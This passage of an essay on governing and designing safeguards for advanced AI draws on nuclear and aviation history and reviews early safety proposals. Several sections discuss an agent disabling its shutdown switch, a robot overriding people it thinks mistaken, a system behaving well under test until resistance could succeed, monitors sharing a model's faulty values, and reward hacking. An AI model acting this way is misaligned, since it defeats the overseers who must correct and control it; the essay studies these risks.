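The most obvious drawback of early rules is that people lose benefits AI could have brought. Amodei began his career as a biologist and expects AI to speed up the treatment of major diseases. If he is right, a long delay would mean that some people stay ill or die when earlier treatment might have helped them. Safeguards also have smaller, everyday drawbacks. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers.

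This harm to patients depends on how long a rule lasts and how much it covers. Six weeks of extra security work before one training run does patients very little harm, while a permanent ban on everything beyond today's models could do them a great deal. Rules on training and internal use also leave people free to use existing systems, which may still have many unexplored medical uses. The objection is therefore strongest against an indefinite ban, and it is a good reason to prefer narrow rules with a review date.

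Critics also argue that if only careful developers obey a rule, it may shift power towards careless ones. This is a real danger with voluntary promises, as Anthropic's rewritten pledge illustrates. The objection is weaker against a law that covers everyone who sells in a large market. The European Union can bar a Chinese or American company from its market, although it cannot stop either from developing a model for use at home.

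Some safeguards are worth having even if nobody else adopts them. A company that keeps its agents off the internet during training prevents them from breaking into other people's computers, and better protection against theft preserves its lead. Competitors' choices matter most when a rule requires a company to give up capability for a long time.

Finally, early rules may fit the wrong technology. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its rules depended mostly on how people would use a system. ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous in late 2022, and legislators had to add duties for them during the negotiations. They chose a threshold based on the computation used in training, but developers have since made large gains by letting finished models reason for longer, which the threshold doesn't measure.

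The Act addresses part of this problem by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law and designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This makes a mistaken rule easier to correct, as Collingridge would have wanted, but it also gives officials more discretion and leaves companies less certain which rules will apply to a model they are planning. A rule based on what a system can do, or on whether people can monitor it, should last longer than one based on how developers trained models in a particular year.

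### Who may decide

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp ask who has the right to make such decisions for everybody else. They describe the study of existential risk as dominated by a small and unrepresentative group. They borrow a definition of an elite as people who have the power to decide but whom a random draw from the population would be unlikely to select. They calculate that one foundation with billionaire founders had given about $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by the end of 2021.

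Their concern goes beyond fairness, because the values of such a group can affect which policies look safe. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe included a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology, so a peaceful world that lasted a billion years without much further invention could count as a catastrophe, as extinction does. Someone who accepts this definition will be reluctant to ban superintelligence for ever, while someone who cares only about preventing extinction might consider such a ban a success.

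Cremer and Kemp also fear that people will use the threat of catastrophe to justify dangerous emergency powers. A government that could inspect every large data centre might use the same power against political opponents or foreign competitors. Cremer and Kemp recommend that the public help deliberate on such policies.

One reply is that a small group is already deciding. Without rules, a few companies choose which systems to build, and people who never agreed to the risk have to live with the result. Altman and Brockman say society ought to decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, but OpenAI and its competitors continue to train more capable models before society has decided.

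The public may be just as cautious as the experts. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for a ban, and most people have thought little about the subject, so different questions or a real public debate could change the result considerably. Still, the poll suggests that an elite would not have to impose limits on AI against the public's will.

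Public deliberation is slow, and a citizens' assembly in one country cannot speak for people in another who face the same danger. Its members would also depend on experts to explain the technology, including experts who work for the companies they might want to restrain. But a legislature does not need to understand every detail of training to decide how much risk it will accept, who must prove that a system meets that standard, and who can stop a project that fails. Specialists can then design the tests. The companies would still have a great deal of influence, but they would no longer set the standard, judge their own compliance and decide when to make an exception.

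## Designing safeguards for a technology that does not yet exist

A legislature can decide how much risk it will accept without knowing how a system works, but somebody then has to design safeguards that meet that standard. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks it is too early to design such safeguards for AI that surpasses human intelligence.

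### The jet airliner of 1925

In May 2024, as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote about the need to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun answered that someone might as well have demanded in 1925 that engineers urgently work out how to control airliners carrying hundreds of passengers over oceans at nearly the speed of sound. It would have been difficult, he wrote in the post that Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces, to "make long-haul passenger jets safe before the turbojet was invented". (He also thought no aircraft had yet crossed the Atlantic non-stop. Two British airmen had done it in 1919, which doesn't hurt his argument.)

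In the better-known version, LeCun said that regulating leading AI models today would be like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, as paraphrased in a Financial Times interview reposted by Today in the Markets. Gizmodo reports that he also called such regulation "counterproductive" and accused its supporters of wanting regulatory capture, in which established firms use rules to keep out competitors.

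Aviation history supports him on the details. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to simulate the cabin pressure changes of many flights, until the metal cracked at the corner of an opening. Nobody in 1925 could have written a useful rule about this, because airliners then had no pressurised cabins. An engineer who worked on airliner safety that year would have learned a lot about wood and fabric, and a strict law might have required manufacturers to keep using those materials.

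But some safety work from that period carried over to jets. In 1915 Britain had set up an office to investigate air accidents, and in 1926 the United States passed a law under which officials licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Neither government needed to know about turbojets to create institutions that would later inspect them, so 1925 was a good time for that work even though it was too early to design the parts of a safe jet.

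The comparison also assumes that people can survive accidents and learn from them. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that it took decades of fine-tuning to make airliners very safe, and the magazine's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Benzinga reports that when Elon Musk objected that aeroplanes crashed often until a federal regulator stopped manufacturers from cutting corners, LeCun replied that this had taken 50 years. Air travel continued after every one of those crashes, but people who worry about existential risk doubt that humanity could survive the equivalent accident with AI.

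LeCun has a safety proposal of his own, so he does not think all early safety work is useless. He wants developers to hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants systems that are safe "by design", not by fine-tuning, which is how developers make language models safe. No such system exists at anything like human level, so he is designing a safeguard for an unbuilt technology. He disagrees with other safety researchers mainly about what that technology will be.

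In 2024 LeCun said nobody had even the beginning of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That is harder to accept now that AI agents have broken into a real company's computers. He still considers language models a dead end, and he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that the industry's bet on their reaching human level is "complete BS". If he is right, much of the safety research on language models may become obsolete. But if systems of the current kind can become dangerous, engineers already have the technology and can work on its faults.

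### What the nuclear engineers needed to know

Nuclear engineers also had to protect people from machines that nobody had run before, and a few of them worried about destroying the world. They needed to know far more beforehand in some cases than in others.

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports ground. The team had installed control rods and rehearsed the whole procedure beforehand. In Fermi's account, published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, one set of rods was automatic, and one man held the rope of a weighted emergency rod while another moved the last rod by hand. A "liquid control squad" stood ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution, which absorbs neutrons.

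They could design these safeguards because they had already measured how uranium and graphite behaved together. A chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, the team had tested each main arrangement of uranium and graphite in separate experiments and found a *k* of 1.07 for the best of them and 1.04 for another. These values assume that no neutrons leak out, and the team could use them to estimate how big a real pile had to be to sustain a reaction.

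They were also lucky that some neutrons emerge late. Suppose *k* is 1.0006 and each generation lasts a thousandth of a second. If all the neutrons emerged at once, the power would double after about 1,155 generations (ln 2 / 0.0006), or 1.2 seconds, leaving little time for a man with a rope to stop the reaction. But physicists had discovered in 1939 that a small share of the neutrons, under 1%, emerge seconds later than the rest. While *k* exceeds 1 by less than that share, the reaction can't grow without the late neutrons, so in this example the power takes roughly a minute to double.

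Fermi's reactor had no radiation shielding or cooling system. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Fermi's calculations persuaded his superior, Arthur Compton, that a runaway reaction was impossible. The government's official historians still called running such an experiment in a crowded city a "gamble". But Fermi knew which number to watch and what value would be dangerous, and he could approach that value slowly. AI developers have no comparable measure of how wrong a system's values are.

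#### A calculation that held for every bomb

During the war some physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse, with each reaction heating the air enough to start more. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the answer in August 1946, a year after the first bombs.

They compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed the highest rate that the size of the nuclei seemed to allow. Even at that rate, the losses were greater than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could make enough air that hot. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that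 even a far larger bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because the hot air would also lose energy to light in another way.

This argument needed almost no knowledge of how to build a bomb. It set an upper limit on what air could do, which applied even to weapons that nobody had designed. Such limits make it much easier to design safeguards for an unbuilt technology, but they are rare. A physicist can add up the energy in a cubic metre of nitrogen, but nobody knows how to calculate the most harm that an AI system of a given size could do.

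Konopinski and his colleagues were less sure at the end. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea, wrote that even the best human intellect "has not imagination enough" to foresee what happens far into new territory.

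The calculation was right. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated it in 1979 and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of about 20 million megatons. But few outsiders could check the original calculation. Bethe (1946) discussed the question publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, while the full report stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus. It's unclear whether the physicists had used the same reasoning before the first test.

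#### Five hundred spare tubes

The first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started in September 1944 and lost power within hours. Its operators pulled the control rods all the way out, but it still shut down.

The engineer Crawford Greenewalt plotted the decline and saw that it followed the pattern of radioactive decay. The physicist John Wheeler then worked out that the reactor was producing iodine, which decayed into xenon-135, which absorbed the neutrons. Nobody had planned for this. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) explains that the physicists had taken all their measurements at or near zero power, where the effect was too small to see. From those measurements they predicted a minimum of about 1,500 fuel channels, which was nearly correct for a reactor that had only just started.

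DuPont, the chemical company that built the plant, had installed 2,004 channels. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. The reactor ran steadily with about 1,950 channels loaded. That was 30% more than the calculated minimum of 1,500, so a 25% margin, or 1,875 channels, would not have been enough.

DuPont's engineers did not need to know about xenon. They knew that chemical plants seldom behave exactly as designed, and according to Bankoff, who took part in the work, a third more capacity was their normal practice. It was knowledge about a class of projects, the kind that Collingridge thought people could have before a particular technology exists. (Bankoff credits the margin to Hood Worthington, while the interviews in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* credit George Graves.)

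The margin also happened to suit the problem. Spare fuel compensates for a reaction that is too weak, but it would have been useless if the surprise had made the reaction too strong. The reactor had separate shutdown systems for that case.

#### The bomb that was too big

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons. The maximum prediction had been 6 megatons according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), or 6 to 7 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

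The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. They supposedly did not realise that fast neutrons would make lithium-7 produce tritium as well. Brookings and many books give versions of this account.

Two Los Alamos physicists, Bates and Chadwick (2024), conclude in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this explanation is false. They confirm that lithium-7 was poorly understood. A paper published on the day of the test put its rate of tritium production, for one type of reaction, at about a seventh of the modern value. But when they simulated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations misdescribed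 how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they say the real reason may never be known.

Bravo's designers were wrong by a factor of more than two, and the accepted explanation for their error was also wrong for 70 years. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make a new technology safe by listing what earlier designers missed. The United States had already exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but that experience did not help enough because the earlier bomb used liquid fuel and Bravo used solid fuel.

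Even without an accurate forecast, precautions that allowed for a much larger explosion could have made people at Bikini safer. Warrior Maven, a military news site, reports that the planners based the exclusion zone and the positions of ships on a yield of about 5 megatons. But a margin on distance alone might have misled them. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so going from 6 to 15 megatons increases it by only 36%. Fallout grows much faster with yield and spreads with the wind. Planners who added a third to every distance would have dealt with most of the extra blast but not with the fallout, which did most of the harm.

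### What AI researchers guessed before language models

Safety researchers in the 2010s had no measurements like Fermi's, because nobody knew what kind of machine advanced AI would be. Each proposal therefore depended on a guess about it:

| Proposal | What it assumed about future AI | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein's agenda (2014) | An agent that reasons explicitly from goals and probabilities | New mathematics, but little influence on how developers train models |
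| Corrigibility (2015) | An agent that maximises a formula scoring every outcome | No agreed formula, but developers now test for the behaviour |
| Learning values from behaviour (2000 onwards) | A system that infers people's aims from what they do | Used in robotics, but not the main method for language models |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) | A system that learns from a score | Several of the problems appeared in frontier models |
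| Learning from human preferences (2017) | A system whose behaviour people can compare and reward | Standard practice |
| Debate (2018) | Two systems that can expose each other's errors to a weaker judge | Encouraging experiments, but no standard use |

In their agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out to develop, before anyone built a highly capable agent, a theory of how one should reason. For example, they asked how an agent should estimate the truth of mathematical claims it has no time to prove, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. In 2016 the institute's researchers published an elegant answer to the first question. Developers of language models have had little use for it, because they train a network instead of writing down how it should reason. Trusting a smarter successor has become a practical problem, but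 the agenda did not solve it.

In AI research, corrigibility includes accepting shutdown. An agent that expects a score of 10 for finishing its task and 0 for being switched off gains by disabling the switch. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong examined a fix that gives the agent a compensating score of 10 when it is switched off. The agent then has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build switches into other machines it makes. If the compensating score is slightly too high, the agent has a reason to get itself switched off. The researchers concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements.

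Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues suggested a different solution, in which a robot has a reason to let people switch it off because it is unsure what they want and treats their decisions as evidence. If an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person, acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it otherwise, for a value of 0, so waiting is worth 5 on average.

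This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). Waiting for a person who errs with probability *e* is worth 9 − 10*e*, so the robot will override anybody it expects to be wrong more than 10% of the time. Learning aims from behaviour is also difficult because the same behaviour fits many aims. Someone who loses to a child at chess may be a poor player or may be letting the child win.

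#### Proposals that lasted

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and other researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five problems. They included reward hacking, harmful side effects and how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. Language models differ greatly from cleaning robots, but developers still train them with scores, so badly designed scores cause similar problems. Another of the five, safe exploration, concerned robots that might break things while learning. It seemed less relevant to chatbots, but has become more relevant now that agents learn by using real computers.

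Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues developed learning from human preferences on simulated robots and video games. A person watched two short clips of behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a reward *r*, with

P(the person prefers A to B) = e^(rA) / (e^(rA) + e^(rB))

If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 88% of the time. A simulated robot then trained on the predicted rewards. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, it learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code.

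The method worked on language models because it only requires people to be able to compare two results, whether those are backflips or conversations. One of its weaknesses carried over too, which is that people can be fooled by results that only look right. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and the person judging could not tell that it wasn't grasping the ball. People who compare two long computer programs may have the same trouble.

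Debate was a response to that weakness. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent is looking for the flaw. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program that could see only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. It identified 88.9% when two debaters claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels.

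In a 2024 experiment, people answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after following a debate between language models, compared with 60% without one. Another study that year found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate, first proposed six years earlier, works for language models in some settings. It remains unproven on work too difficult for any human to judge, where developers would need it most.

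#### How much hindsight flatters the survivors

The proposals that carried over to real systems assumed little about how the machine would work inside. They required only a system that learns from rewards or a person who can compare two outputs. Proposals that assumed a particular inner structure, such as an explicit formula for goals, were less useful when developers built something else. Several early researchers also described a problem correctly but proposed a solution that nobody could use. When designs change, a good description of what might go wrong seems more likely to remain useful than a method for preventing it.

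But this pattern was harder to see in 2016. It was reasonable then to guess that general AI would plan explicitly, since the programs that beat the best human Go players combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. If that approach had led to general AI, the institute's agenda might now look far-sighted. It may still look better if future systems pursue goals more consistently than today's do.

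The most successful proposals also helped to shape the technology they anticipated. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, where colleagues used their method to turn language models into assistants, so its success reflects their closeness to the engineering as much as their foresight. A researcher who predicts correctly but has no connection with the people building the technology may have no effect on it.

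### Safeguards that must work the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that even a safeguard of the right kind, tested on real systems, may fail when people need it. Developers can test it only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, because if a test on a stronger one failed, there might be no chance to run another. Eventually they must rely on it with a system that could overpower humanity, and that system will differ from every one they tested. For example, it will have more options and may understand the safeguard better than its designers do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

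Passing many tests does not remove this difficulty. If a safeguard never fails in 3,000 independent trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but only if the real uses resemble the trials. Hanford's physicists had excellent measurements at low power, but at high power xenon built up and stopped the reactor. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might also recognise a test and behave well until it no longer had to.

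Christiano replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that people have to succeed on the first attempt that really matters, but argued that they can still learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. LeCun goes further and holds that human-level AI will not arrive as a single event, a view that the software company Lokad endorses on its blog. He also expects that it will not escape human control, according to the host's summary in the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. On this view, AI will not jump suddenly from harmless to unstoppable, so engineers can correct each system before building a slightly better one.

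A numerical example shows how much gradual progress can help. Suppose a system can do irreversible harm once it scores above 80 on a scale of capability, and a safeguard stops working above 60. If developers go straight from a system at 50 to one at 90, the safeguard first fails on a system that can do irreversible harm. If they go up 5 points at a time, people will see it fail on four systems (at 65, 70, 75 and 80) while they can still recover.

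Now suppose the safeguard stops working only above 85. Every system up to 80 behaves well, so small steps give no warning. In most machines, a fault that appeared only after the point of no return would be a coincidence. But a system that wanted power and could plan might cause this deliberately, by cooperating until resistance was likely to succeed. Early warning therefore depends largely on whether weaker systems try too soon and get caught, as clumsy ones have so far, or whether developers can detect the intention before a system acts on it.

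Seeing a fault helps only if people have time to understand it. Leona Woods Marshall, a physicist at Hanford, recalled that an earlier reactor at Oak Ridge had shown signs of a problem that might have been a neutron-absorbing poison, but nobody could prove it. Gradual progress had given the experts a clue, but they missed what it meant. The larger reactor went ahead, and its spare tubes saved it.

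Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the last step involves conditions nobody has tested. But that alone doesn't support their conclusion that it will almost certainly fail, because engineers sometimes get new things right the first time. Fermi's team did, though it had already measured the relevant physics. Researchers would have a stronger reply if they could predict from weaker AI systems how the next one will fail, publish the prediction before anyone trains that system, and be right several times in a row.

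### Safeguards that need little knowledge of the design

Some safeguards can work even if nobody knows how the dangerous technology will operate. The simplest is a safety margin. An AI developer can apply its strictest controls well before tests show a dangerous ability, or give an agent fewer permissions than it seems able to handle. Past forecasting errors can help the developer decide how large the margin should be. If models have often had abilities that were forecast for the next generation, the developer can give each model the safeguards planned for its successor.

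Safety margins fail when people add them to the wrong quantity, as they would have by adding distance at Bikini, or when the surprise is larger than the margin. They also protect less against something that looks for weak points, as a capable AI system with the wrong values might, than against traffic on a bridge.

#### Scanning the horizon and watching for signs

Horizon scanning is an organised search for little-noticed developments that could become important. Experts typically nominate issues, score them anonymously, discuss them and score them again, so that confident speakers have less influence over the result. The practice is part of what scholars call anticipatory governance, which, according to *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), people have tried in national security, climate policy and new technologies such as self-driving cars.

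The conservation scientist William Sutherland and colleagues checked one of their horizon scans after ten years. Of the 15 issues picked in 2009, five had become widely important, including microplastic pollution. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. That is a respectable record for spotting obscure issues, but it doesn't show how many important developments the group missed, which is the more dangerous kind of error when the concern is extinction.

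The results of a scan also depend on who takes part. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* argues that experts alone are shaping the use of AI in nuclear plants, probably aiming for plants that no longer need people to keep them safe. A panel that shared this aim might never list the loss of human operators as a danger. Listing a danger also doesn't prevent it. Safety researchers described reward hacking years before it became common in language models, yet developers still train models with scores that reward cheating.

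In a 2021 paper, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to identify early-warning signs of powerful AI capabilities. They called these signs canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. Experts would name the milestones on the way to a capability, then draw arrows showing which milestones make others possible. A milestone with many arrows leading out of it is a good canary, because reaching it would bring several others closer. Governments and the public could watch for it and prepare before the full capability arrived.

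Suppose experts think that reliable long-term memory would lead to AI systems that run projects for weeks, learn on the job and keep secrets from their users. Memory would then be a better warning sign to monitor than any one of these abilities, and nobody would have to know how developers will achieve it. But the experts may be wrong about which advances lead to which abilities, and AI could gain these abilities without reliable long-term memory. LeCun and the developers of language models would probably disagree strongly about which advances matter.

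A warning sign may also come too late to be useful, as the first successful mirror bacterium would. Or people may disagree about what the sign means. People often redefine an AI milestone once a machine reaches it, and a company with a product to sell has a reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor. Miners knew what to do when a canary collapsed, and the AI companies' safety frameworks also fix a response beforehand, but each company still judges for itself whether the sign has appeared.

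#### Layers

No single measure has to be perfect if others stand behind it. In a 2020 paper Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided protection against extinction into prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting, response, which stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience, which keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail:

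P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response then fails) × P(resilience then fails)

Multiplying chances of 10%, 20% and 10% gives 0.2%. Halving any one of them halves the result, so a society that cannot improve prevention may do just as well by improving one of the others. This approach suits an unfamiliar technology, because stored food or a good system for coordinating emergency responses can help against dangers nobody has identified.

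Multiplying the layers' failure rates is misleading if one cause can defeat several layers. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where prevention fails, the cause is an AI system that can defeat both response and resilience. The chance that all three layers fail then rises from 0.2% to about 1.2% (0.10 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02)), nearly six times as much.

Hanford's reactor had nine horizontal control rods, with 29 vertical safety rods above it in case those failed. Because an earthquake might bend the channels and block every rod, the engineers added a third system that dropped small boron balls into the reactor. The balls had replaced a tank of boric acid, which would have stopped the reaction but probably ruined the reactor permanently. After a false alarm, workers could remove the balls with a vacuum cleaner and restart within three or four days. Operators are more likely to trigger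 a safeguard promptly if a mistake would shut the plant down for a few days rather than ruin it.

Layers of AI safeguards can share a weakness in the same way. If a developer uses copies of one model to do the work, watch for misconduct and review the alarms, a single fault in the model's values may affect all three tasks. Using different models would help, though perhaps less than it seems, since developers train them on much the same text with similar methods. Simple controls that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as cutting off a computer's network connection, complement model-based safeguards better because they fail for different reasons.

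Resilience is the least developed of the three. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will be better placed to face one that threatens extinction, because it will have more resources and better ways of cooperating. This is a sensible reason to prepare for ordinary disasters without waiting for agreement about exotic ones. But *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, found nowhere that is resilient against all of them. Australia did well across the widest range, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. The qualities that help also conflict, since the isolation that may protect an island from a pandemic may also cause it to run out of spare parts.

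The study covered dangers such as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics, most of which would not pursue the survivors. Distance and food stores protect people from a hazard that eventually passes. They would do far less against an AI system that had already taken power and had a reason to keep it, so nearly all the protection against that danger has to come from prevention and an early response.

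## When early work is worth more than late work

Researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe may prepare for the wrong technology if they start today, or run out of time if they wait. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) gives one reason to work late and four reasons to work early.

### One reason to wait and four to start

Ord's reason for waiting was that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. He called this nearsightedness. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, and who might then learn that another risk was more serious, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Something similar happened to several safety proposals of the 2010s, which assumed a kind of AI that developers did not go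 on to build.

The reasons for starting early mostly concern other kinds of work. One is course setting, which means correcting a wrong direction. Suppose a movement is training hundreds of specialists in one risk when it would do better with people who could work on any risk. The sooner somebody notices, the less training is wasted.

Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that takes little to maintain. A student who gets a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50. An organisation that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 also benefits in every later year.

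Growth means using effort now to get more effort later. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation doubles in real value in two or three decades, and recruits can bring in more recruits. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early might well yield a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

Serial depth matters when a job has many stages and each must wait for the one before. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, even if there are more of them. Ord was least sure of this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years. He gave a better example in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin (Wiblin, 2026). He described arms-control negotiators who worked out that a country could saw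 its weapons in half with a huge circular saw, in view of the other side's spy planes. He thinks people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

Ord concluded that people should first set the direction, build skills and recruit, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He guessed that specific research done now might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might have ten times the value. He allowed some exceptions, since a little early research can show whether a risk is real and can attract serious academics, who rarely join a field that only discusses possible future research.

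Ord was writing when surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and researchers can now plant faults in real AI systems and test remedies. They can see much more clearly than in 2014 which work on AI is likely to help, so Ord's reasoning now supports far more direct work on AI risk than it did then.

### A worked case

Suppose, for example, that early effort has a 20% chance of fitting the technology people eventually build. If it fits, it achieves ten times as much as the same amount of late effort (a leverage of 10), so its expected value is 0.20 × 10 = 2. Late effort has a 90% chance of fitting, but only a 60% chance that there is still time for it, so its expected value is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

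Early effort therefore wins by nearly four to one, and it would win with any leverage above 0.54 / 0.20 = 2.7. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Value of early effort | Value of late effort | Leverage at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| Early effort has only a 5% chance of fitting | 0.5 | 0.54 | 10.8 |
| Time is certain to remain | 2.0 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
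| Time has only a 20% chance of remaining | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Early effort has a leverage of only 2 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 2.7 |

All the inputs are guesses. The 60% is a forecast of when a technology will arrive, and experts disagree about such dates by decades. Past proposals could suggest roughly how often early work fits, but there are few of them, and researchers would argue about which ones succeeded. The leverage of 10 comes from Ord, who called it only "quite plausible".

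The example also combines two numbers that seldom apply to the same work. Ord's factor of ten was for growth and course setting, which do not depend much on the technology's final form. Training a capable official might have an 80% chance of being useful and a leverage of 10, for a value of 8. A technical fix for a machine that nobody has designed might have a 20% chance of fitting and a leverage of 2, for a value of 0.4, which is less than late effort is worth. The original example therefore seems to undervalue early general work and overvalue early specific work.

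The calculation also simplifies by treating fit and time as unrelated. A technology that arrives soon will probably resemble what exists now, so early work is most likely to fit when nobody has time for late work.

### Preparing for an early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015) modeled that possibility in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone he knew of thought the later dates were much more likely, but he argued that work on the early dates might still be worth more.

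The argument assumes we don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose making AI safe could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and the total is equally likely to fall between 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much work. One extra researcher-year raises the chance by about 1.4 points after the first 10, but by only about 0.14 points after the first 100.

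If AI arrives soon, people will have done less safety work by then, so each extra year of work counts for more. In Cotton-Barratt's model,

value of work for an early date / value of work for a late date = (pE/pL) × (nE/nL) × (rL/rE)

where *p* is the chance that AI arrives in that period, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is all the work that people will have done by the time they need it. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Preparing for an early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable, even though a late one seemed over four times as likely.

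In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, which favours the late dates because growth has longer to continue. This lowered the ratio to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, where 3 is the median estimate of how much more past work had gone into the late problem. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

The estimates are the weak part, because only five people supplied most of them and they differed widely. The first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. The structure of the argument is more useful than its output, because it shows how an unlikely date can deserve a large share of the effort. Cotton-Barratt also suggested that it might not get that share because people who spend 20 years preparing for early AI will look foolish if it does not come early, even if the gamble was sensible.

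More than half of his 20-year window has passed, and the argument continues. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It points out that later dates give people time to build up money, staff and understanding. If those resources grew by 10% to 25% a year, as they have in the effective altruism movement, they would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

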